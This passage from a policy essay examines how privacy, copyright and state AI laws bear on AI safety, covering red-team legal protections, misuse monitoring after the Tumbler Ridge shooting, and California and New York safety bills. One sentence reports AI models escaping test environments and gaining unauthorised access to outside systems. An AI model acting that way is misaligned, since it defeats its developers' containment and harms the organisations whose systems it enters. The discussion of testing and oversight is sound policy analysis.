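A privacy authority has no obvious role if a chatbot teaches a novice to make a dangerous virus. Sceptics can fairly conclude that even perfect enforcement of privacy law would not address the worst risks. Enforcement might also mislead the public, because people who hear that a regulator has approved a chatbot could assume that someone has checked what it can do.

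Defenders of the privacy route can reply that a new safety regulator would need investigators, legal powers and experience with reluctant companies, all of which privacy authorities already have. The strongest evidence is how often these authorities have stopped or slowed AI products. In January 2025, less than two years after the ChatGPT ban, the Garante blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek (Chiara, 2025). X's pause in November 2026 is another example. Each time, the authority acted under an existing law.

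The argument about staff is weaker. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines totalling €47,000, according to PPC Land. Ireland's authority has imposed billions of euros in fines, but noyb says it has collected only 0.6% of the money. These authorities seem too stretched to take on the risks of biological weapons, and few of their lawyers could judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. A safety regulator could borrow their procedures for demanding documents, but it would have to hire its own scientists.

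Precedents can also help companies. OpenAI's victory in Rome shows that opening a subsidiary in another country can end an investigation, although OpenAI said it was already planning its Irish office before the bug. The AI Act largely avoids this problem for general-purpose models because the European Commission is in charge of enforcing the rules for them.

### The proposal to ease AI training

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU technology law. One change would state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. EU governments kept this idea in their negotiating position, which they agreed on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced.

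*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the change would mainly protect developers from legal challenges, since many already rely on legitimate interests. They would not need consent but would presumably still have to pass the usual balancing test. The governments did not accept everything the Commission wanted. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that they kept the GDPR's current definition of personal data. Keeping it limits how much information companies can treat as outside the law.

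Privacy groups oppose the proposed change to AI training. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation", and Max Schrems warned of a data "land grab" in the Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reports that other campaigners describe it as a blanket permission and that the political camps in the European Parliament are still far apart. The proposal is not yet law. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the governments.

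If it passes, authorities will find it harder to argue that a developer had no legal basis for training. That was one of the Garante's charges against OpenAI, and it is among the most direct ways to get an order to delete a model. Authorities would keep their powers over security breaches, children's data and misleading privacy notices. Safety advocates would probably lose little, because no European authority has yet used the lack of a legal basis to stop a model with dangerous abilities. But noyb would lose much of its leverage over AI developers, which would make it somewhat less useful to the safety advocates it has unintentionally helped.

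## Outside testing and misuse monitoring

Privacy authorities can make a developer examine its own systems. But copyright and privacy rules can restrict outside academics who test a chatbot and company staff who look for dangerous users.

### A request to test AI without breaking copyright law

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998, forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. Breaking the lock can be illegal even if the person never copies anything. A court can award up to $2,500 for each violation, and someone who breaks locks deliberately for profit can go to prison.

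Congress expected this ban to interfere with some lawful activities, so every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption lets researchers break locks on software to look for security flaws. It clearly covers searching for bugs that would let a thief into a bank's computers, but less clearly covers testing whether a chatbot gives racist advice or explains how to make a poison, because such answers are not security flaws in the usual sense.

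For the 2024 round, a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection for security researchers, and a group of academics wanted to broaden it to cover "trustworthiness" research in general. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), their examples ranged from discrimination to toxic output and copyright infringement. One study they cited tested chatbots on 13 kinds of forbidden request, including malware and physical harm. The broader exemption would thus have protected some research that matters to AI safety advocates.

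The supporters argued that legal uncertainty was already deterring researchers. As evidence, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) cited in an August letter the large number of people who had signed an open letter on the subject. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, also supported the researchers.

Most of the opposition came from copyright interests. Two organisations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs pointed out that manufacturers now put AI into televisions and disc players, so an exemption for "AI systems" might let people break the digital locks on films. A coalition of creators and copyright owners complained that the researchers had not identified the locks they needed to break, and accused them of using the process as a "back-door mechanism to create new law". ACT, a trade association for app developers,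 thought policymakers should decide the matter elsewhere.

These opponents were worried about piracy and about setting a precedent for other software. None of them argued that chatbots should go untested. If they had prevented useful research, they would have hindered the safety advocates without disagreeing with them.

### Why the Copyright Office refused

The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024, adopting the Register's advice in full (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024). The Register, Shira Perlmutter, had considered a narrower version of the request, limited to generative AI that people use over the internet. She thought the research itself was probably lawful, and that all four fair use factors would favour the researchers if it did raise a copyright problem.

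She refused for two reasons. The first was that the researchers' main difficulty came from the companies, not section 1201. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can close a tester's account even if copyright law permits the testing, and an exemption would not require the company to reopen it.

Her second reason was that the researchers did not seem to be breaking digital locks. Most federal trial courts that have considered the question have held that logging in with a valid password does not break a lock, even if the user then does something the contract forbids.

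The U.S. Copyright Office also doubted that getting a chatbot to produce a forbidden answer gives anyone access to a copyrighted work. The answer comes from a model on the company's servers, and the user may never reach that model directly. Nobody has settled whether copyright protects models, either.

Perlmutter suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with the issue, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes another official, Suzy Wilson, as saying the refusal was not a statement on the underlying policy.

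The losing side was fairly pleased. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning "actually good news", because the Office made clear that common research methods do not by themselves violate section 1201. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report software flaws, had supported the request. Its *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* agrees that the decision reduced researchers' legal risk but notes that it fell short of the full protection they wanted.

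This reading seems fair, but a judge need not follow the Register's view of the law, and an exemption would have given researchers a firmer defence. Perlmutter also said she was finding only that section 1201 did not forbid research that violated a service's terms, not approving of it. A company could still sue for breach of contract or invoke computer crime law. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking statute, but that policy does not stop a company from suing.

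The copyright groups opposed the exemption and it failed, but they did less damage than this result suggests because the exemption would not have removed the main obstacle. Some of the groups had said so themselves, arguing that the researchers' real problem was the services' terms of use.

In the new round, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027. The Office intends to renew every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research should continue until October 2030. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the researchers' group disclose.io, counted four petitions to renew it.

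GitHub's *Developer policy update* lists model inspection and safety research among the newer problems with section 1201, so the debate continues. To succeed where the 2024 petition failed, supporters of an AI exemption would need examples of researchers stopped by a digital lock, not just by a contract or a closed account.

### Promises not to sue or ban testers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, had already proposed protections for people who test AI systems in good faith and responsibly report what they find. It asked AI companies to promise not to sue these testers (a legal safe harbour) and not to close their accounts for the testing (a technical safe harbour). To stop criminals from posing as researchers, a university or another independent body could approve testers in advance, or a company could offer a proper appeal to anyone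 it had banned.

The second promise matters because researchers often use one account for all their work. Reid Southen, a film concept artist, lost his account with the image generator Midjourney after he showed that it could produce near-copies of film stills. He was looking for copyright infringement, but a biosecurity researcher testing for dangerous abilities could lose an account in the same way, so artists and safety advocates need the same rule.

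Account bans also affect which models researchers study. Longpre and colleagues observed that independent testers have concentrated on Meta's open models, partly because nobody can close a tester's account once the model is downloaded. A tester who avoids bans this way may learn a lot about a model that is less capable than the leading closed ones.

Some of the proposal has since been adopted voluntarily. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in January 2026 HackerOne launched a framework for how organisations should authorise, support and protect good-faith AI research. It extends a similar 2022 framework for ordinary software, and protects researchers only from organisations that choose to adopt it.

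The EU's code of practice is stronger, because a regulator can ask whether companies have kept their promises. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically. Among other conditions, evaluators must not use their access to endanger the public, and if they come across confidential user data, they must collect only what they need and delete it as soon as the law allows. Each company still decides which evaluators get access.

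A developer's promise not to sue also does not bind anyone else. A tester who makes a chatbot recite a chapter of a novel has copied the chapter, and the publisher could still sue. A tester who extracts somebody's phone number may have duties under the GDPR. Fair use and the GDPR's provisions for research would often protect such testers, but a doctoral student may not want to pay a lawyer to check whether they apply.

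A safe harbour also does not give anyone a right to test. *Policy Pulse* reports that Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks in 2026, after some of its earlier models escaped from test environments in July and gained unauthorised access to systems at three organisations. Anthropic now requires outsiders who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a hardened environment, with no internet access by default. This restriction had nothing to do with copyright or privacy, and a promise not to sue would not have prevented it.

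Britain may reconsider its own hacking law. Members of the House of Lords from several parties have proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, through which the government is also seeking powers over foreign AI companies. The amendment would give ministers 12 months to report on whether good-faith security researchers need a legal defence. The committee had not reached the amendment by early September.

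### Sensitive data for bias tests

Privacy law causes a different problem for people who test AI systems for discrimination. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a tester usually has to know people's ethnicity.

Suppose a company's AI system selects 300 of 1,000 white applicants (30%) and 36 of 200 Black applicants (18%) for interview. That gap would worry most employment lawyers. A tester who doesn't know the applicants' ethnicity sees only that the system chose 336 of 1,200 people, or 28%, and has no reason to suspect a problem. Testers sometimes guess ethnicity from names or postcodes, but wrong guesses can hide a real gap or create a false one.

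The GDPR bars organisations from using data about ethnicity, health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless an exception applies. The best-known exception is explicit consent, but people who refuse may differ from those who agree, which can distort test results.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, allowed companies developing "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit, to use sensitive data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A company had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It also had to control who could see the sensitive data, record why it needed the data, and delete it once the bias had been corrected or the storage period had ended.

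Another condition barred the company from passing the sensitive data to other parties or letting them see it. A university auditor would therefore struggle to get the applicants' records. The company could run the auditor's test itself and send back the totals, but the auditor would have to trust that it had run the test properly.

Lawmakers widened the permission in 2026 by amending the AI Act. The amendment is part of the Digital Omnibus, the same package as the proposed GDPR changes, but is already law. It moves the permission into a new Article 4a and extends it to other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI systems as well as those that develop them. The Commission had also proposed relaxing the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but data protection authorities objected and lawmakers kept the stricter wording. Lawmakers also postponed the main duties for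 high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so many companies got permission to use the data well before they had to check for bias.

Safety advocates gain little directly from this. A hiring tool that rejects Black applicants does serious harm, but not the kind they mainly work on. Privacy law is barely an obstacle to most tests of catastrophic risk. For example, testing whether a chatbot can help someone grow a virus doesn't require medical records.

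But Article 10(5) does show how to write an exception for testers. The EU named a purpose, required proof that nothing less intrusive would work, and set rules for storing and deleting the data. The Americans who asked for an exemption from section 1201 struggled to define which systems, devices and research it would cover, and their opponents exploited this.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Testing can show what a model is able to do, but a company has to look at people's conversations to find out who is using the model to plan serious harm.

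On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, most of them children, at a home and a school. Ten days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because managers concluded that the account's activity did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

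OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. It defended its earlier decision partly on privacy grounds, saying that reporting people too readily could cause distress and harm, especially to young people.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives and demanded changes. By the end of February, the company had promised more flexible criteria for contacting the police, a direct contact for Canadian officers, and better detection of banned users who return. It admitted that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. It also said it would have reported the first account under the new criteria.

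Privacy law had not prevented OpenAI from going to the police in June. Canada's federal privacy statute lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, or when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a crime is about to happen. American law also allows disclosure in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. These laws do not require a report, so the company had to decide for itself how much weight to give privacy.

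It is also unclear whether a report would have saved anyone. The police already knew the household and had once taken guns from the home, then later returned them. A warning from OpenAI might have led them to act, or they might only have added it to an existing file.

### Privacy objections to monitoring

The obvious response to Tumbler Ridge is to require companies to report more people. Privacy advocates object that almost everyone reported would be innocent, and the arithmetic supports this objection.

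Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. The company's software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only one in every thousand other users. It therefore flags about 100,000 innocent people, or more than 1,000 for every attacker it catches. If employees then read the flagged conversations and clear 99% of the innocent users, they will still report about 1,000 innocent people. Even if they recognise all 90 attackers, more than nine in ten reports will be about someone harmless, such as a crime novelist or a teenager with violent thoughts and no plan.

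These numbers are invented, but attackers are so rare that no realistic improvement in the software would eliminate the problem. A wrong report can do serious harm, such as sending armed police to someone who is mentally ill. And people who know that a chatbot may report them may stop talking about their violent thoughts, including people whom the chatbot would have persuaded to get help.

The objection is weaker against a lower threshold for calling the police, which is what OpenAI's critics mostly wanted in this case. The software had already flagged the attacker, and employees had discussed the account. A lower threshold would have meant more reports about people whose privacy the company had already invaded, without requiring it to read anyone else's conversations. Someone can therefore oppose wider scanning and still think that OpenAI should have called the police.

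The case matters to AI safety advocates because companies look for would-be bioterrorists in much the same way. There are presumably even fewer of them, and they could do much more harm, so a company could justify more false alarms. But local police may not know what to do with a report that somebody has been asking odd questions about virology.

Monitoring also works only where the company runs the model. A person who downloads an open model can use it without anyone watching. If strict monitoring drives the most dangerous users to open models, ordinary users will lose some privacy for a smaller gain in safety than the company's figures suggest.

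### Studying conversations in groups

Companies can learn a lot about misuse without employees reading individual chats. Anthropic described one method, Clio, in December 2024. An AI model first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and the model gives each group a title and a description. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, and another AI check removes descriptions that might identify someone. Employees see a list of topics, such as "help with job applications", and the size of each.

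Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics it already knew, and Clio recovered the right pattern of topics about 94% of the time. Clio has also found real misuse, including a network of accounts that were using similar requests to generate spam for search engines. No single conversation looked alarming, so a filter that judged chats one at a time would probably have missed the network.

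In misuse investigations, a few authorised employees can trace a suspicious group of conversations in Clio back to the accounts behind it. This makes Clio more useful for safety but less private. Users must also trust the AI model to leave out private details, with no mathematical guarantee that it will.

Researchers at Google proposed a method with such a guarantee in 2025, called Urania. It uses differential privacy, a technique that adds carefully chosen randomness to the results. Let D be a set of conversations and D′ the same set without one user's data. For any possible set of results S, the method M must satisfy

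P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers. In words, the published results would be almost as likely if that user had never touched the chatbot. An outsider who reads them can therefore learn very little about any one person.

Unfortunately, that includes someone planning a massacre. If the results are nearly the same with or without the Tumbler Ridge attacker, nobody can use them to find the attacker. Clio's minimum group size has a similar effect, though with less mathematical certainty. Both methods are meant to hide individuals, so better engineering can't fix this. They can show a company or regulator that more people are asking about explosives this month, but to find one dangerous person, a company has to examine individual accounts.

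### Short retention and supervised access

A company can also limit how long it keeps conversations. Under Anthropic's privacy policy in 2025, when a user deleted an ordinary chat, the company removed it from its systems within 30 days. If its software had flagged a chat for breaking the rules, the company could keep the text for up to two years and the software's risk score for up to seven. This policy gave investigators the records they were most likely to need, while most users lost little privacy.

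An exception for flagged accounts works only if the software recognises the danger in time. The attack in Tumbler Ridge came about eight months after OpenAI banned the attacker's first account. A strict 30-day deletion rule would have erased the evidence long before then. The exception would have preserved it, but not the records of someone whose questions seemed harmless at first. Courts can also override deletion rules by ordering a company to keep chats it would normally delete.

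Without access to the records, the public also has no way to check how OpenAI applies its criteria, which it said it had improved after Tumbler Ridge. A company could let approved auditors read records in a secure room or on a locked computer without taking copies away. The EU's Digital Services Act already does something similar for social media. National regulators approve researchers, who can then obtain data from the largest platforms to study risks to society if they protect personal information.

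The same arrangement could give auditors deeper access to the models. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only type questions and read answers will miss problems they could find by examining a model's internal workings and the developer's documents. The paper suggested secure facilities as one way to protect trade secrets.

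Supervised access would have been well suited to the question Tumbler Ridge raised, whether employees had made the right decision about an account they had already seen. It would be less useful for showing how often employees get such decisions wrong. Suppose a company has cleared 100,000 flagged accounts, 20 of which belong to people who are planning an attack. An auditor who reads 1,000 of the accounts at random has about an 18% chance of finding any of the 20. The auditor could improve the odds by starting with the accounts employees disagreed about, but only if the company had recorded the disagreements.

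## Performers' support for California's AI safety bills

In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have made the largest AI developers hire outside auditors. The bill, by the San Francisco senator Scott Wiener, was meant to prevent catastrophes such as a pandemic started with an AI model's help. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 125 entertainment figures asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. He vetoed it 12 days after signing two laws that the union had wanted for its own members.

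### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for its strictest duties. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have needed a safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely before training it. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and they could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable.

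The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model killed people or did serious damage. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat offence.

The bill also protected employees who reported violations. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember who later introduced AB 412, told LAist that she helped add this protection because people in the industry felt muzzled by non-disclosure agreements.

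Two AI safety groups, Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, sponsored SB 1047 together with Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Elon Musk and the service workers' union SEIU supported the bill. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress opposed it. Opponents warned that AI companies would leave the state, that China would take the lead, and that open-source developers would suffer. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any large developer doing business in California, so moving its headquarters would not exempt a company.

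### Why performers backed it

On 11 September, The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) made public SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom about SB 1047. The union described the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons and called it "a measured first step". It also cited harms its members already knew, including deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses.

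The entertainment figures published their letter on 24 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024), the signers also included the producer Shonda Rhimes and SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher. They thanked Newsom for the two laws he had just signed for performers, then wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone".

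The contents of SB 1047 are better evidence of its supporters' motives than their public statements, because people who want a governor's signature usually say they are thinking of everyone. The bill would not have raised actors' fees or stopped studios from copying their voices. SAG-AFTRA was following 18 other AI bills that year, mostly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* reports that SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had backed outside its own industry. The union and the signers therefore allied with the safety advocates deliberately.

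Some of them probably had other motives too. Many people in Hollywood feared for their jobs and resented technology companies. The comedian Adam Conover, who made a video supporting the bill, dismissed much of the talk of a robot uprising as marketing but thought the industry's billionaires were creating real risks. The president of the National Organization for Women, which also wrote to Newsom, saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold big technology companies accountable. Supporters with such motives are still deliberate allies if they also want to prevent a disaster, but they might prefer a bill about wages or deepfakes the next year.

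It is hard to tell how spontaneous the campaign was. An anonymous person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signers wrote the letter, and the actor Sean Astin sent Newsom his own detailed letter. But the bill's sponsors were recruiting influencers, and their campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, offered talking points and draft scripts for short videos. Someone who reads from a script may well believe it, but the number of videos is a poor measure of how much Hollywood cared about catastrophic risk.

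### Two laws signed and one bill vetoed

On 17 September, a week before the entertainers' letter, Newsom signed AB 2602 and AB 1836 at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles. Both laws concern digital replicas, computer-made imitations of a real person's voice or appearance.

AB 2602 restricts contracts that let a company use a replica in place of a performer's own work. The contract must describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and a lawyer or union must have represented the performer. A studio that scans an extra for one film can no longer rely on a vague clause to use the scan in others. AB 1836 requires anyone who uses a replica of a dead performer to get the estate's consent first. The performers' union had called both bills a legislative priority.

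Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Even before then, some of the celebrities felt he had "played them", according to The Verge's anonymous source. They suspected he had signed the replica bills with great fanfare to make people think he had signed every AI bill the celebrities cared about. Others still trusted him to sign SB 1047.

The performers got their laws on 17 September and lobbied harder for SB 1047 a week later, in a letter that the union's leaders signed. This counts against the simplest version of the suspicion, that Newsom gave them a separate settlement so that they would stop pressing for the bill.

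A subtler version is that Newsom expected the veto to do him less political harm because he had already pleased the actors, which could be true even if no performer changed sides. There is a hint of this in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), where he told the legislature that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. He did not mention performers, but the replica bills were among the AI bills he signed that month, so laws the union had won for its members helped him argue that he was already acting on AI.

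Newsom objected mainly to the design of SB 1047. He thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on more evidence.

These reasons do not fit together very well. Newsom worried about harming innovation, but a bill that also covered small models would have burdened more start-ups. At a technology conference shortly before the veto, he talked about the bill's possible "chilling effect" on open-source developers and about keeping California dominant in AI. Industry pressure, or sympathy with the industry, therefore explains the veto at least as well as a plan to divide the performers from the safety advocates.

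Newsom could also decide on each bill separately. On 19 September, NAVA (2024), an association of voice actors, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, asked him in a letter to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, the training data law. He signed AB 2013 and vetoed SB 1047. Asking for two bills in one letter is much weaker than combining their duties in one bill, because the governor can sign the bill he finds easier to accept and veto the other.

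The replica laws had clearly not satisfied SAG-AFTRA, which kept lobbying on AI after the veto. It sponsored AB 412 in March 2025, and in October, TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'* reported that the union had thanked Newsom for another law on performers' likenesses. But both campaigns were about performers' own rights, so they are weak evidence that the union still cared about catastrophic risk.

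### Did the celebrities change votes or text?

The entertainers' letter cannot have changed any legislator's vote on SB 1047 or any of the bill's wording, because it appeared almost four weeks after the legislature passed the bill. The Assembly passed the final version by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service. SAG-AFTRA may have lobbied privately over the summer, but its public campaign also began after the votes.

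Others can claim more influence over the bill's text than performers can. Legislators replaced a requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a weaker requirement to take "reasonable care". According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, many of the late changes reportedly followed suggestions from Anthropic, which then gave the bill cautious support.

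By September only Newsom's decision remained, and the performers had some reason to think he would listen. Several signers had supported him in the 2021 recall election, and J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that a bill like this depended on "who the last person on the call was".

The performers failed to get the governor to sign SB 1047, but they may have made it harder for him to drop the subject. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he soon appointed experts to recommend a different approach. Nobody can separate the performers' effect from everyone else's. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies had also signed a letter, and the bill's sponsors counted over 4,000 calls to the governor's office, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary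 now can assist*.

The performers might have had more influence earlier, before the Assembly voted on SB 1047. Overriding a veto in California takes two thirds of each house. The Senate had passed the bill by more than that, but the Assembly was six votes short, with 15 members not voting. Even with those six votes, an override was unlikely, because the legislature had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years.

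### SB 53, the narrower law

Newsom's expert group published its report in June 2025. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener used many of the report's recommendations in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presents the law as protecting the public while letting the industry grow.

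SB 53 mostly requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risk, whereas SB 1047 would also have required specific safety measures. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety plan** | Had to include set measures, such as a full shutdown | Developer chooses the measures but must publish the plan and follow it |
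| **Release** | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of risk assessments |
| **Outside audits** | Required | Not required; developer must describe its use of outside assessors |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Whistleblowers** | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the most serious safety risks |
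| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of training computing cost, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| **Cloud customers** | Computing companies had to check who was training large models | No such duty |

SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, including unreleased ones. This requirement matters a good deal for loss of control.

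The bill became weaker as it went through the legislature. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed the audits and cut the maximum fine to address opponents' concerns. The new maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold.

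They also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident, so a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. A biosecurity official would want to know while there was still time to stop the thief from using the model.

The opponents, business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, objected to the fines, the reporting deadlines and the risk to trade secrets. There is no sign that anyone gave up the audits in return for a concession to performers or copyright holders.

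Several unions supported SB 53, including SEIU and the California Federation of Labor Unions. SAG-AFTRA is not among the registered supporters listed in the committee's analysis or in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). It could still have written to Newsom directly, as it did in 2024, or left the matter to the labour federation. But it was publicly sponsoring AB 412 at the time, so it may have put its effort into that bill instead.

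SB 53 also needed less help from celebrities. The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before the final votes. Most of the groups that had fought hardest for SB 1047 were still involved, but the text had changed enough for part of the industry to accept it. This suggests that famous supporters are no substitute for a bill that the governor and some developers will accept. To gain that acceptance, safety advocates gave up the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

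### Where privacy groups stood

In March 2024, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024) took a "support if amended" position on an early version of SB 1047. The label is misleading, because EFF wanted legislators to keep only the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, which would have removed the rules on dangerous models.

One of EFF's objections was about privacy. The bill required companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to collect information about their customers and keep it for seven years. EFF feared that officials could demand this information, or order a model shut down, without clear limits. Safety advocates wanted the customer checks so that nobody could secretly train a dangerous model on rented machines. These aims conflict, and a shorter retention period would only partly resolve the conflict.

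EFF also argued that worrying about distant catastrophes took attention away from harms AI was already causing. It opposed the safety advocates on this version of the bill, though it agreed that developers should assess their models' risks.

SB 53 left out the customer checks, and some privacy groups supported it. Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance, backed the bill from the spring of 2025, and the Public Interest Privacy Center did so later. EFF is not listed as a supporter or an opponent. Dropping the checks probably made the bill easier for privacy groups to accept, but legislators may have dropped them for other reasons, such as the cost to cloud companies.

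### New York's two kinds of law

In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed both an AI safety law and laws for performers. On 11 December, she signed two bills at SAG-AFTRA's New York office that the union had championed, according to NYC CLC's *Gov. Hochul Signs Union-Backed A.I. Bills at SAG-AFTRA New York Office*. One requires consent before anyone uses a dead person's digital replica in a film or similar work. The other requires advertisers to tell viewers when an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer", a computer-made person who looks real.

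Cooley's *New York Enacts 'Synthetic Performer' Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) lists penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law may help human models compete for work, but telling viewers that a performer in an advertisement is synthetic does not make powerful AI models safer.

The safety law was the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature had passed in June with support from AI safety groups including Encode. Like SB 53, it requires the largest developers to have a safety plan and report serious incidents, but it gives them only 72 hours to report. Hochul signed it about a week after her visit to the union.

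Hochul's visit looked much like Newsom's in 2024, but this time the safety bill also became law. A governor who signs laws for performers does not necessarily treat them as a substitute for safety rules. However, Hochul agreed to sign the safety bill only after legislators agreed to lower the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

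## Federal preemption and the offers made to creators

Congress can undo much of what performers and safety advocates won in California and New York. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Both are called preemption. Many AI companies want it because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and since 2025 Republican leaders have repeatedly tried to pass it. To win votes, they have offered protections for children and performers, and later rules on catastrophic risk.

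### One clause against many laws

The House of Representatives passed the first version of the preemption clause in May 2025. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The main exception was for laws that treat AI like any other technology. The clause could have suspended California's training data law, its rules on replica contracts, and state privacy rules on automated decisions. It would also have covered the catastrophic-risk laws that California and New York were still writing.

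A coalition against preemption is much easier to form than a coalition for a joint AI bill. A Nashville singer and a biosecurity researcher would normally ask for different bills and might compete for the same committee's time, but they need the same vote to stop preemption. They don't have to agree on what "safety" means or on the text of a new law, because they only want to keep the laws they have or hope to get.

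The alliance between creators and AI safety advocates against federal preemption is easy to break up. Lawmakers can exempt digital replica laws from the preemption clause, which leaves singers little reason to keep fighting it.

Federal preemption threatens performers more than publishers because a performer's rights in her voice and appearance come mostly from state law. Copyright is already federal law, and states can do little to change it, so a publisher's main interest in state AI law is the disclosure of training data.

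### The moratorium of 2025

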